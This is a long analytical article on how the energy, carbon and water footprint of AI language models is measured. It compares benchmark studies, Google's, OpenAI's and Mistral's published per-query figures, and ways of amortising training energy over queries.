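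Conversions between chips are also unreliable. Oviedo and colleagues multiply B200 results by 2.8 to get H100 equivalents, a factor they again derive from a ratio of throughputs. The median saving that Chung and colleagues measured implies a factor of about 1.5, and their largest saving, for one big reasoning model, implies more than 5.

Rankings of models by energy use carry over between chips much better than absolute figures do. Yang and Armour ran the same configurations on four platforms with similar memory. Compared with a current workstation card, a pair of older cards used about twice the energy, and one of Nvidia's server chips used 23% to 39% less. But the models ranked in almost the same order on every platform, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A buyer can therefore use measurements from someone else's hardware to tell which model uses less energy, as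 long as both run full batches.

Longer answers use more energy per token as well as more tokens. On problem-solving tasks with reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 32B wrote 7,035 tokens on average, 11 times as many as in conversation. Each answer in progress takes up memory on the chip, and longer answers take up more, so the largest batch that fitted fell from 512 answers to 128. Energy per token rose from 0.151 to 0.312 joules. With 11 times the tokens at about twice the energy per token, each answer used 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh), 23 times as much as in conversation.

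The same effect appears within a single long answer. Yang and Armour let four reasoning configurations write up to 128,000 tokens and found that the last 8,000 used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000. By then the server could work on only 19% to 37% as many answers at once, but its GPUs still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power.

A model's energy per token therefore varies with the batch size, the chip, the precision, the length of the text and even the token's position in the answer. Multiplying a token count by a rate measured on short chats will underestimate the energy used in long reasoning, probably by a factor of two or more.

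### Comparing 86 models under full load

Yang and Armour, of the University of Oxford, measured what models can do and how much energy they need to do it. They tested 86 checkpoints (released versions of a model's parameters) from 11 model families. The models ranged from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. Some checkpoints can run with reasoning on or off, which brought the total to 134 configurations.

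The seven benchmarks cover instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The six hardware platforms range from a gaming card to a server with eight H100s, and each ran models that fitted in its memory. The energy figures come from running the benchmarks' own prompts, in full batches throughout. Output was capped at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and a response that hit the cap before giving an answer counted as wrong.

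In the main comparison, 61 of the 82 configurations used more energy than another that scored at least as high. They typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much, depending on the platform. In an extreme case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B with reasoning off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh.

Yang and Armour give those two energy figures "per attempt", meaning one pass through an entire benchmark, averaged over the seven benchmarks. Reading 1,307 Wh as the energy for one question would overstate it by a factor of hundreds or more on most of them.

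Their figures per correct answer do refer to single questions, and they include the energy spent on wrong answers. Among the 29 configurations that scored at least 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at medium effort to 50 Wh for GLM-4.7 with reasoning on, a 33-fold spread. Hardware explains some of this, since gpt-oss-120b ran on a workstation card and GLM-4.7 on eight H100s. Most of the spread probably comes from the models, because hardware changed energy use only about fourfold in the four-platform comparison.

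Yang and Armour also checked whether numbers that are easier to obtain could replace energy measurements. Ranking configurations by tokens generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens on the same card, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. The number of parameters active for each token predicted energy use even less well.

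They did not test API prices, but their cost data suggest why price is also a poor guide to energy use. To match the throughput of one workstation card, a buyer would need hardware costing roughly $24,000 to $34,000, while a year's electricity for the chips would cost $500 to $1,700. Even if the hardware lasts five years, it costs several times as much as the electricity, so a price that covers both will mostly follow the cost of the chips.

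### How much reasoning adds

Many open models let the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the parameters, which allows a clean comparison. Yang and Armour compared the two modes in 44 pairs, each on the same hardware. Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points. In eight of the 44 pairs, the score was lower with reasoning on. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7.

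The output limits held down both numbers. With reasoning on, 17% of answers hit the limit, compared with 3% when it was off. In the four Qwen configurations that lost the most, the share was between 25% and 62%. Raising the limit above 32,000 tokens for four reasoning configurations added 7 to 25 points on AIME 2026 and multiplied energy use by 1.1 to 6.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of the four at 32,000 tokens to first at the highest limit. The factor of 3.7 is therefore an average for particular tasks and limits, and it would probably have been higher if the limits had been higher.

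Other studies report that reasoning multiplies energy use by anything from less than 2 to more than 100. On a home graphics card, Zähl and colleagues measured increases from 1.7-fold for one small model to 7-fold for another. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao's *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2025) found that asking a small Llama model to reason step by step multiplied energy use by 120 to 150. The press widely reported AI Energy Score's average, but with two different figures. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) gave it as 100 times, and Fortune's copy of the story (2025), published a day later, gave it as 30 times.

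| Study | Energy with reasoning | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zähl and colleagues | 1.7 to 7 times | same model answering 15 mixed prompts without reasoning |
| Yang and Armour | 3.7 times on average | same model on the same seven benchmarks, with output limits |
| Chung and colleagues | 23 times | same model in ordinary conversation, a different task |
| AI Energy Score, in Fortune | 30 times on average | models without reasoning, or with it switched off |
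| Wilhelm and colleagues | 120 to 150 times | same model answering with a single token |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the baseline. Wilhelm and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which the model normally answered with one letter. With reasoning, it could write up to 512 tokens. The multiplier is huge mostly because the original answer was so short, and it would have been smaller if the model had normally explained its choice in a paragraph.

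The extra energy used for reasoning varies widely among the models on AI Energy Score's leaderboard. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is listed at 0.018 Wh per query for text generation and 9.5 Wh for reasoning, more than 500 times as much. The text-generation answers must have been very short to use only 0.018 Wh, or about 66 joules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasons at every setting, and its energy use rose by only 60% from low to high effort. An average of such different ratios depends heavily on which models the tester includes.

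Batch size also changes the multiplier. In the one-at-a-time tests by Zähl and colleagues, reasoning raised energy per token by less than 10%, so nearly all the extra energy came from writing more tokens. On a full server, long answers also leave room for fewer other requests, which raises the energy per token. One-at-a-time tests miss this effect, although they overstate the energy of answers both with and without reasoning.

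"Reasoning uses 30 times more energy" therefore means little without a model, a task and an output limit. A checkable claim would be that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's GPU energy by a certain factor on AIME, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens and a full batch.

### Is one-at-a-time testing still useful?

AI Energy Score justifies its batch size of 1 as a way to keep results comparable. The best batch size depends on the chip, the software and how long users will wait, so a test that allowed batching would partly measure the tester's skill at tuning a server. A single-request test is also easy to run. Developers of closed models can run it themselves in a sealed software package and submit the results without revealing the model. The test is also realistic for a home computer with one user.

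People close to AI Energy Score know its limits. In a post about gpt-oss, Hugging Face acknowledged that batching and lower precision would improve on the measured efficiency. Sasha Luccioni, who led the project, also co-wrote the study that found the 12.5-fold saving. The later CLEER project tests many batch sizes.

The figures may be too high for commercial services. Elsworth and colleagues at Google call a batch size of 1 "likely not representative" of production. Google, like Microsoft, benefits from lower estimates, but the university groups in Michigan and Oxford also found that a batch size of 1 gives higher figures.

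Single-request tests may also rank models in the wrong order, which is a more damaging problem. The stars would still be right if batching cut every model's energy use by the same factor, but in Yang and Armour's small test the factor ranged from 2.9 to 18.5. Two models that tied at batch size 1 could therefore differ about sixfold on a full server. An 8-bit model could likewise use more energy than its 16-bit version in the test but less in service. For someone choosing a model for a busy website, the ranking from a full server is the better guide.

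Full-server tests, by contrast, understate energy per query, because real services have quiet hours and often keep batches small so that replies arrive quickly. Yang and Armour warn against applying their numbers to lighter loads. A commercial service running Llama 3.1 70B on similar chips would probably use more than ML.ENERGY's 0.04 Wh of GPU energy for a typical chat query and far less than AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh. The exact figure would depend on how full the provider keeps its servers.

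## What companies' own figures include and leave out

A provider knows how full its servers are and how many prompts they answer, so it can measure what outsiders have to estimate. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a figure for a single ChatGPT response in June 2025, the French developer Mistral AI gave one for its assistant Le Chat in July, and Google gave one for Gemini in August. Google described its method in the most detail, so its figure is the easiest to check.

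### How Google arrived at 0.24 Wh

Elsworth and colleagues listed every language model that serves the Gemini app, including the supporting models that route prompts, classify them or rank possible answers. They then identified the machines that ran each model. Each machine combines one or more trays of AI chips with a host tray, which holds an ordinary processor and memory. Google measures the power each tray draws at its power supply, so the readings reflect the load on a working service.

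For every machine and every hour, Google multiplies the average power by the time the machine spent on a model, including time it stood idle. It then multiplies by the PUE of the data centre campus and adds up the results:

*energy for a model = sum over machines and hours of (power × time × PUE)*

Google divides this total among overhead, idle machines, AI chips and the chips' hosts. Overhead is the part that applying the PUE adds, and idle energy is the machines' idle power multiplied by their idle time. Google splits the rest between the chips and their hosts in proportion to the power each drew. It then divides each part by the number of prompts the model handled over the same period of at least a day.

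Google also calculated a narrower figure to imitate a typical benchmark. It counted only active AI chips in the 10% of its data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The result was 0.10 Wh, the top left figure in this table.

| Energy per prompt, May 2025 | Most efficient 10% of data centres | All data centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.04 Wh | 0.06 Wh |
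| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Building overhead | 0.01 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.17 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The component figures are consistent with each other. Chips, hosts and idle machines across the whole fleet use 0.22 Wh per task, and multiplying that by Google's average PUE of 1.09 gives 0.24 Wh.

Google's figure for its AI chips' energy use rises from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh when it includes less efficient data centres, and the total reaches 0.24 Wh when everything besides the chips is counted too. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, call the 0.10 Wh figure "an optimistic scenario at best", and Google deserves some credit for leading with 0.24 Wh. A company could count the same equipment and still report 0.17 Wh by measuring only at its most efficient data centres.

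### What "median" means in Google's figure

Google's energy figure for "the median prompt" is one model's average energy per prompt. To choose the model, Google ranks its models by that average, from lowest to highest, and counts through their prompts in that order until it reaches half of the day's total. It reports the average for the model that served the halfway prompt. People usually take "the median prompt" to mean the middle one when all prompts are ranked by energy use, but Google can't rank prompts individually because its meters can't separate those that share a machine.

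Suppose an invented service has three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 0.2 Wh |
| Standard | 30% | 0.5 Wh |
| Reasoning | 10% | 10 Wh |

The light model serves the median prompt, so Google's method gives 0.2 Wh. The mean over all prompts is 1.27 Wh, more than six times as high. The reasoning model accounts for 79% of the energy, but the reported figure would stay at 0.2 Wh even if that model used twice as much energy. If the light model's share of prompts fell from 60% to 45%, with the standard model taking over those prompts, the reported figure would rise to 0.5 Wh without any change in the models.

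Google's figure is therefore neither a true median nor a mean for the whole service. Long answers from the model at the halfway point raise that model's average, so 0.24 Wh could be more than most of its prompts use. Long answers from models higher in the ranking don't affect the figure. Elsworth and colleagues rank models one at a time and don't explain how they treat a prompt that passes through both a small routing model and a main model.

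One reason for choosing a median was that it is steadier over time. A mean would rise and fall with the number of energy-intensive prompts, which varies a lot, even if most users noticed no change.

Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* accepts that reasoning but rightly objects that Google published no percentiles and no energy per token. Google could also have published the mean without measuring anything more, because its method already requires an average and a prompt count for every model. It may have left out the mean partly because anyone with an estimate of Gemini's traffic could have used it to work out the service's total electricity use.

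### What the 33-fold fall measures

Google also reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives the starting point as 7.91 Wh. That is more than twice de Vries's 2023 estimate of 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT, which critics later called far too high. The two services ran different models, so Google's figure doesn't confirm his estimate, but by Google's measure a typical prompt to a major chatbot did use several watt-hours in 2024.

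Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of machines, which multiply to about 32. They don't name the models or break down the factor of 23. The likely causes they list include better chips, narrower number formats, designs that use fewer parameters per token, and smaller models such as Gemini Flash, which Google trains to imitate its larger ones.

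Using a small model instead of a large one for everyday prompts saves energy, but it doesn't make either model more efficient. Google's median is especially sensitive to this change because it depends on which model serves the median prompt. In the hypothetical service above, raising the light model's share from 45% to 60% would cut the reported figure by 60% without any technical progress.

The 33-fold fall therefore supports the claim that Google used much less energy to answer a typical prompt in 2025 than in 2024. It does not mean that AI computing in general became 33 times more efficient, or that Gemini's total energy use fell. Vahdat and Dean say the findings do not indicate future performance. Google's total electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025, according to Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026).

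### What Google left out

Elsworth and colleagues exclude users' phones and computers and the internet connections that carry prompts to Google, because Google does not control them. They also leave out the networks inside Google's data centres, which they describe as negligible for text prompts without giving a number. They exclude data storage and leave training to future work.

Google's figure covers only text prompts to the Gemini app, not images or video. Mytton points out that it leaves out Google's other AI products, including the AI answers in its search engine and the models it sells to developers. He also asks whether it covers data centres that Google rents from other companies.

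The Decoder, a technology news site, calls Google's comparison with nine seconds of television "classic PR". It argues that the comparison draws attention away from the billions of prompts people send, and that Google never says how long a typical prompt is. In Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*, Savannah Goodman, Google's head of advanced energy labs, explained the company's focus on text. She said that there was little consensus on how to measure the impact even for text, and that a text figure was what Google had been asked for most consistently.

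Google reasonably started with text prompts, but that doesn't explain why it left out their lengths. Without them, readers can't tell whether Gemini's 0.24 Wh reflects an efficient service or short answers. The Decoder lists code generation among the omissions and questions whether reasoning models are covered, but Google's method includes every language model that serves the app, so text prompts that ask for code or long reasoning should be in the data. If those prompts mostly go to models above the median, they still don't affect the result.

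No outside auditor has checked the per-prompt figures. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers the 2025 totals for energy, emissions and water at Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not energy per prompt. It gives those totals only limited assurance, which is a lower standard than a full audit.

### Carbon from the grid and carbon from contracts

Companies convert electricity use into carbon emissions with an emission factor, the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which also counts other greenhouse gases) emitted per kilowatt-hour. A location-based factor is the average for the grids where a company uses electricity. A market-based factor also reflects the company's contracts for renewable and other carbon-free power. In 2024, Google's location-based factor was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, and its market-based factor was 94.

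| Carbon per prompt of 0.24 Wh | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.083 g | 0.023 g |
| Mainly making the hardware | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total | 0.093 g | 0.033 g |

Google published the market-based total, rounded to 0.03 g. The location-based total for the same prompt on the same machines is nearly three times as high.

The carbon figure for the narrower boundary also appears to be wrong. At 94 g per kilowatt-hour, 0.10 Wh of electricity produces about 0.009 g. Elsworth and colleagues list 0.016 g in their table, which matches the 0.17 Wh of the full boundary at the best data centres. They give the total as 0.02 g in the table but 0.01 g in the text.

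The gap between the two accounting methods grew in 2025. Ernst & Young's report gives Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy as 15.1 million tonnes by location and 2.8 million by market. *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) puts the company's electricity use at 43 terawatt-hours. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives roughly 350 g per kilowatt-hour by location and 65 g by market. These factors are approximate because the totals include offices. For a prompt that still uses 0.24 Wh, they give about 0.085 g by location and 0.016 g by market. The market-based figure for electricity would fall by about 30% in a year, even though neither the prompt nor the grids had improved.

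Most of the reduction from contracts is in North America, where they cut Alphabet's reported emissions from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million. In Asia and the Pacific, the reduction is only from 2.2 million tonnes to 1.9 million. Google applies one average emissions factor to all its data centres, so contracts for wind and solar farms in America lower the reported emissions of a prompt processed in Asia.

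The Decoder objects that buying renewable energy certificates doesn't reduce the emissions from a data centre's actual power supply. This fairly describes the local grid, but long-term contracts can also help pay for power plants that developers would not otherwise build. Mytton considers a market-based figure justified for a worldwide fleet and wants the location-based one published beside it. The location-based figure is better for comparing how efficiently two AI services run, because a company can't lower it just by signing more contracts. Watt-hours are better still, because the location-based figure also depends on where the servers are.

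The accounting method also affects Google's claim that the carbon footprint of a median prompt fell 44-fold in a year. Emissions from electricity fell 47-fold, more than energy use did, because the market-based emissions factor also fell, from 135 to 94 g per kilowatt-hour. With location-based factors of 366 and 345 g, those emissions would have fallen 35-fold, from about 2.9 g to 0.083 g.

### Water at the data centre and at the power plant

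Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water per prompt, about five drops, covers water that evaporates while cooling its data centres. They consume 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, so a prompt that uses 0.22 Wh there consumes 0.25 mL. Rounding probably explains the small difference. Google consumes about 80% of the water it withdraws, so counting withdrawals instead would give a little over 0.3 mL.

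Many power plants also evaporate water for cooling, and Google doesn't count this water. Mytton says electricity generation accounts for more of the total water consumption than on-site cooling does. In November 2026, Mukherjee reported in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers put the real figure far higher once this water is counted. Vahdat and colleagues acknowledge the indirect use but repeat the five-drop figure.

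Google gives no factor for the water that power plants evaporate, but each litre evaporated per kilowatt-hour would add 0.24 mL to a prompt's water use. At an assumed 3 litres, a prompt would use about 1 mL in total, or twenty drops instead of five. The true number depends on which plants supply the electricity, because wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water to run.

Counting only on-site water can also make one company look much better than another. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Amazon's data centres used 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that rate, 0.22 Wh of computing would use about half a drop. But Vahdat and colleagues note that air cooling, which avoids evaporating water on site, can take more energy than water cooling. A company that switches to air cooling may therefore use less water on site but more at power plants, which the published figure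 leaves out.

### Altman's 0.34 Wh

Altman gave his figure in a single parenthesis in a post on his personal blog, which Willison (2025) quotes in full. He wrote that the "average" query uses about 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water. He didn't say what counts as a query, whether "average" means a mean or a median, or which equipment the figure covers. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a real number to compare with high media estimates but noted how much was missing.

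Altman's water figure probably covers only cooling at the data centre. Dividing his 0.32 mL by his 0.34 Wh gives 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is between Google's 1.15 and the industry average of 0.84 that Amazon cites, according to PPC Land.

It is much harder to infer what the 0.34 Wh figure covers. If it covers only AI chips, Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy would raise it to about 0.6 Wh, but if it already covers everything, it needs no correction. The figure is close to several outside estimates for short chats, but these are too uncertain to show which is true.

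Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT and Google's 0.24 Wh for Gemini don't show that ChatGPT was less efficient. Google's figure is a median, which long queries may barely affect. If Altman's is a mean, long queries raise it, and Gemini's mean could well be higher than 0.24 Wh.

### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle assessment, which aims to count a product's environmental effects from raw materials to use. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the study, according to Willison. Neither Google's figures nor Altman's had that kind of outside review.

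Mistral's life cycle assessment covers Mistral Large 2, then its flagship model. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* gives the totals for training and 18 months of use as 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral also counted the minerals used in hardware, expressing them as the equivalent of 660 kg of the metal antimony.

Mistral reports 1.14 g of CO2e and 45 mL of water for each additional 400-token response (about 300 words). It gives no figure in watt-hours.

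| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "median" text prompt | "average" query | 400-token response |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | not given |
| Carbon | 0.03 g, market-based | not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL, cooling only | 0.32 mL, source not stated | 45 mL, life cycle |

Mistral's figures are about 35 times Google's for carbon and 170 times for water, but readers can't work out from them how much more energy Le Chat uses. Mistral's 1.14 g of CO2e would correspond to 12 Wh at Google's market-based emissions factor and 3.3 Wh at its location-based one. Its 45 mL of water would correspond to 39 Wh at Google's rate of on-site water use. That is implausibly high for generating 300 words, so most of the water was probably used outside the data centre, for example to generate electricity or manufacture chips.

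Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's 0.26 mL of water as orders of magnitude less than Mistral's 45 mL, but Google's figure covers only cooling water, while Mistral's covers a whole life cycle. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which company runs its servers more efficiently. Mistral's figure is better than Google's in one respect, because it is for a response of a stated length. Outsiders could compare much more if a company reported metered energy, as Google does, for a response of fixed length, as Mistral does.

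### No newer figures in 2026

Google was still relying on its May 2025 measurement in 2026. Vahdat and colleagues repeated it in April. Google's June environmental report repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold reductions, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* also repeats them and adds that nobody has independently verified the estimates. For ChatGPT, Adolf was still citing Altman's 0.34 Wh at the end of October. Google and OpenAI appear to have published no newer per-query figure in 2026, and Anthropic appears never to have published one.

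The 2025 figures describe models that are more than a year and a half old. Google reports that its energy per median prompt changed 33-fold in one year, so it could have changed a great deal since. Better chips and smaller models would lower it, while more reasoning in everyday answers would raise it. Google warns that the number can change with new models and with how people use chatbots. A business that enters 0.24 Wh per prompt in its 2026 carbon accounts is using a figure that Google has published only for May 2025.

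## Adding training and development to the cost of a task

Google left training out of its 0.24 Wh, and most other per-query figures leave it out too. But a developer uses a great deal of energy and money on a model before it answers anyone. Amortisation spreads that one-time cost over the tasks the model later does:

*cost per task = running cost + (development cost × share allotted) ÷ lifetime tasks*

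The costs can be in watt-hours or dollars. The share allotted is the part of the development cost assigned to one kind of task, and lifetime tasks are the number of tasks of that kind the model completes before the company retires it.

Suppose a model takes 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 100 billion Wh, to develop and then answers a billion queries a day. If it stays in service for six months, it answers about 183 billion queries, and development adds 0.55 Wh to each. If it lasts two years, development adds only 0.14 Wh. If answering a query uses 0.3 Wh, the total per query is 0.85 Wh over six months of service and 0.44 Wh over two years. Nobody knows at launch how long a model will last, so an amortised figure for a new model depends on a forecast.

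### How much energy a training run takes

A figure of 100 GWh is realistic for a large training run. Ostrovsky says recent frontier models take around 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into a dollar cost by dividing their number by a chip's working speed and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price. It assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second that runs at 15% to 35% of that speed in the main stage of training and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

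At 25% of peak and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. At Epoch AI's earlier figure of 1,050 watts per chip, the chips would use about 118 GWh. Newer chips would need less energy because they do more operations per joule.

Comparisons with towns and households are harder to convert. Ostrovsky writes that the final training run of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If that means household electricity, it is about 17 GWh, based on Ostrovsky's 29 kilowatt-hours a day per household and 2.5 people per household. If it means all the energy Americans use, including motor fuel, heating and industry, it is more than 300 GWh. The larger number fits a frontier training run much better, but a reader who knows only the comparison could be wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

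### Dividing the cost between chats and agents

Dividing development equally among queries treats a one-line question and a long coding job as the same thing. Suppose that 990 million of the billion daily requests are short chats, with 500 tokens of input and 300 of output. The other 10 million are agent jobs the size of Hausfather's typical session, as he described it on The Climate Brink: ten million tokens, of which 0.4% are output. A chat uses 0.3 Wh to run and an agent job uses 600 Wh. Over six months, the 100 GWh could fall on them in any of these ways:

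| Development divided by | Agents' share | Added per chat | Added per agent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1% | 0.55 Wh | 0.55 Wh |
| Output tokens | 57% | 0.24 Wh | 31 Wh |
| Running energy | 95% | 0.03 Wh | 52 Wh |
| All tokens, including re-read ones | 99% | 0.004 Wh | 54 Wh |

Allocating training and development energy by token instead of by request assigns most of it to agent jobs. The amount added to a chat falls by more than half or by more than 99%, depending on which tokens are counted. Even the largest allocation adds only 9% to the energy of an agent job, because running the job already takes so much.

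No measurement can settle which division is right, because the same training run produced the model for everyone. Dividing by running energy is probably the best default because it reflects the work each request causes. A count of all tokens gives a re-read token the same weight as a newly written one, even though re-reading takes less energy. A company might prefer to divide by revenue, arguing that it builds stronger models for paying customers, but free chats would then carry no development cost.

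### How much development to count

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about $500 million of that going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, to generating artificial training data and to models that OpenAI never released.

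Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs and compared it with the company's research spending, allowing three months between spending and release. Final runs made up 22.6% of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

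If the 100 GWh in the example covers only a final run, these shares imply total development energy of roughly 440 to 1,040 GWh. Spread over six months of queries, that adds 2.4 to 5.7 Wh per query instead of 0.55 Wh. The choice of what to count therefore changes the per-query figure here even more than the choice between six months and two years.

The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although this is too low because the research spending on video stays in the total. Z.ai's research figure covers only the computing it bought from other companies. All three shares also measure money rather than energy. Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, and idle chips draw less power, so the multiplier for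 energy is probably smaller than the one for dollars.

There is a good case for including failed experiments in the cost of developing a model, just as an agent's failed attempts are included in the cost of a working repair, because developers can't tell beforehand which ideas will work. But research results also go into later models, so a company that charges an experiment in full to this year's model should not charge it again to next year's.

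The final run has become harder to define. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further, often by rewarding correct answers to problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* put the computing used for the reasoning training of o1-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model, at probably less than 10% of that used to pre-train GPT-4o. It also found that the computing used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. For a newer model, a figure that covers only pre-training could leave out a large part of the training cost.

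Several products can also share one pre-trained model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical scores for predicting text at the end of pre-training, as one would expect if Anthropic built all three on the same base. If so, the base's lifetime runs from the first model's release until the last is retired, and its cost should be divided among the queries to all three.

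Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, raises a similar problem. Suppose the large model took 100 GWh to train and the small one took 5 GWh. If the company never releases the large model, all 105 GWh should be spread over the small one's queries. If it sells both, it has to split the 100 GWh between them to avoid counting it twice.

The answer is less clear when the two models belong to different companies. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Even at 4 Wh each, those exchanges would have used only about 52 MWh, or 0.05% of the example's 100 GWh. MiniMax benefited from Anthropic's much larger spending on developing Claude, but none of that spending appears in MiniMax's accounts.

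A full energy or carbon figure has to include the energy used to make the chips, which a data centre's meter doesn't record. If a dollar figure uses rental prices, it already includes the cost of buying the chips, and adding that cost again would count it twice. Chips outlast most models, so the figure for a training run should include manufacturing only in proportion to the share of the chips' lifetime that the run used.

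### Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh

Ostrovsky's figure for Epoch AI is 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message. It is one of the few figures that include development, but he gives no formula, model lifetime or rule for choosing what share of development energy to count.

The likely split can be worked out from Epoch AI's other estimates. Ostrovsky says a reply takes about 100 trillion operations, the same number Epoch AI used in 2025 to estimate 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o. If running the model still takes 0.3 Wh, development adds another 0.3 Wh.

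A simple rule that divides each year's research energy among the same year's queries would give that result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly equally between research and inference, so the rule would double the energy per query from 0.3 to 0.6 Wh. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, and those proportions would raise 0.3 Wh to about 0.75 Wh.

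This reconstruction may not match Epoch AI's method, but the rule has the advantage of not requiring a guess about a model's lifetime. Its weakness is that this year's research mostly produces next year's models. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so those models will probably serve far more queries than today's. For a company growing that fast, the rule assigns too large a share of training and development to current users.

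### When training belongs in the figure

Training belongs in the average cost of a service, which is the total cost divided by the number of tasks, but not in the marginal cost, which is what one more task adds. A person who decides not to send a message saves the energy needed to answer it, but not the energy the developer has already used to train the model.

Mistral AI's figure of 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent per additional response is marginal. Outsiders can't calculate the average because Mistral's published total does not separate training from use, as Willison (2026) complains.

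People who want every figure to include training argue that the marginal view leaves nobody responsible for training. Each user can truthfully say that the model already existed, but companies train models because they expect millions of people to use them. Heavy use this year also encourages a company to train a larger model next year. Ostrovsky describes this link, saying that larger models are more capable and attract more customers. Makers of other products count their factories in whole-life assessments. A company that charged only its marginal cost would also never earn back its development spending.

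Critics reply that an average misleads anyone making a small decision. Ostrovsky calculates that a household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. His calculation is about additional messages, but it uses the 0.6 Wh figure, which includes development. If running the model takes 0.3 Wh per message, the household could send nearly 1,000 messages a day before adding 1%.

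Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question should use the marginal cost. A business preparing its carbon accounts has better reason to use the average, because if every customer reported only marginal emissions, none of their accounts would include the emissions from training. A very large customer is somewhere in between, since losing it might change what the developer builds next.

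A developer deciding whether to build a model has to count the energy for both training and inference, because using more for one can reduce the other. For example, a developer can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one that takes more energy to run. If the extra training takes 20 GWh and saves 0.05 Wh per query, the savings equal the extra training energy after 400 billion queries, or 400 days at a billion a day. A figure for inference alone would include the savings but leave out the 20 GWh, even if the company retired the model after six months, before it had saved that much.

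### A search mistaken for a training run

One of the best-known estimates of AI's footprint comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The paper estimated that one architecture search, in which software trains and compares thousands of possible model designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. News reports often presented this as the footprint of training a single AI model. The paper's estimate for training one large language model of the time, without a search, was about 87 kg, more than 3,000 times lower.

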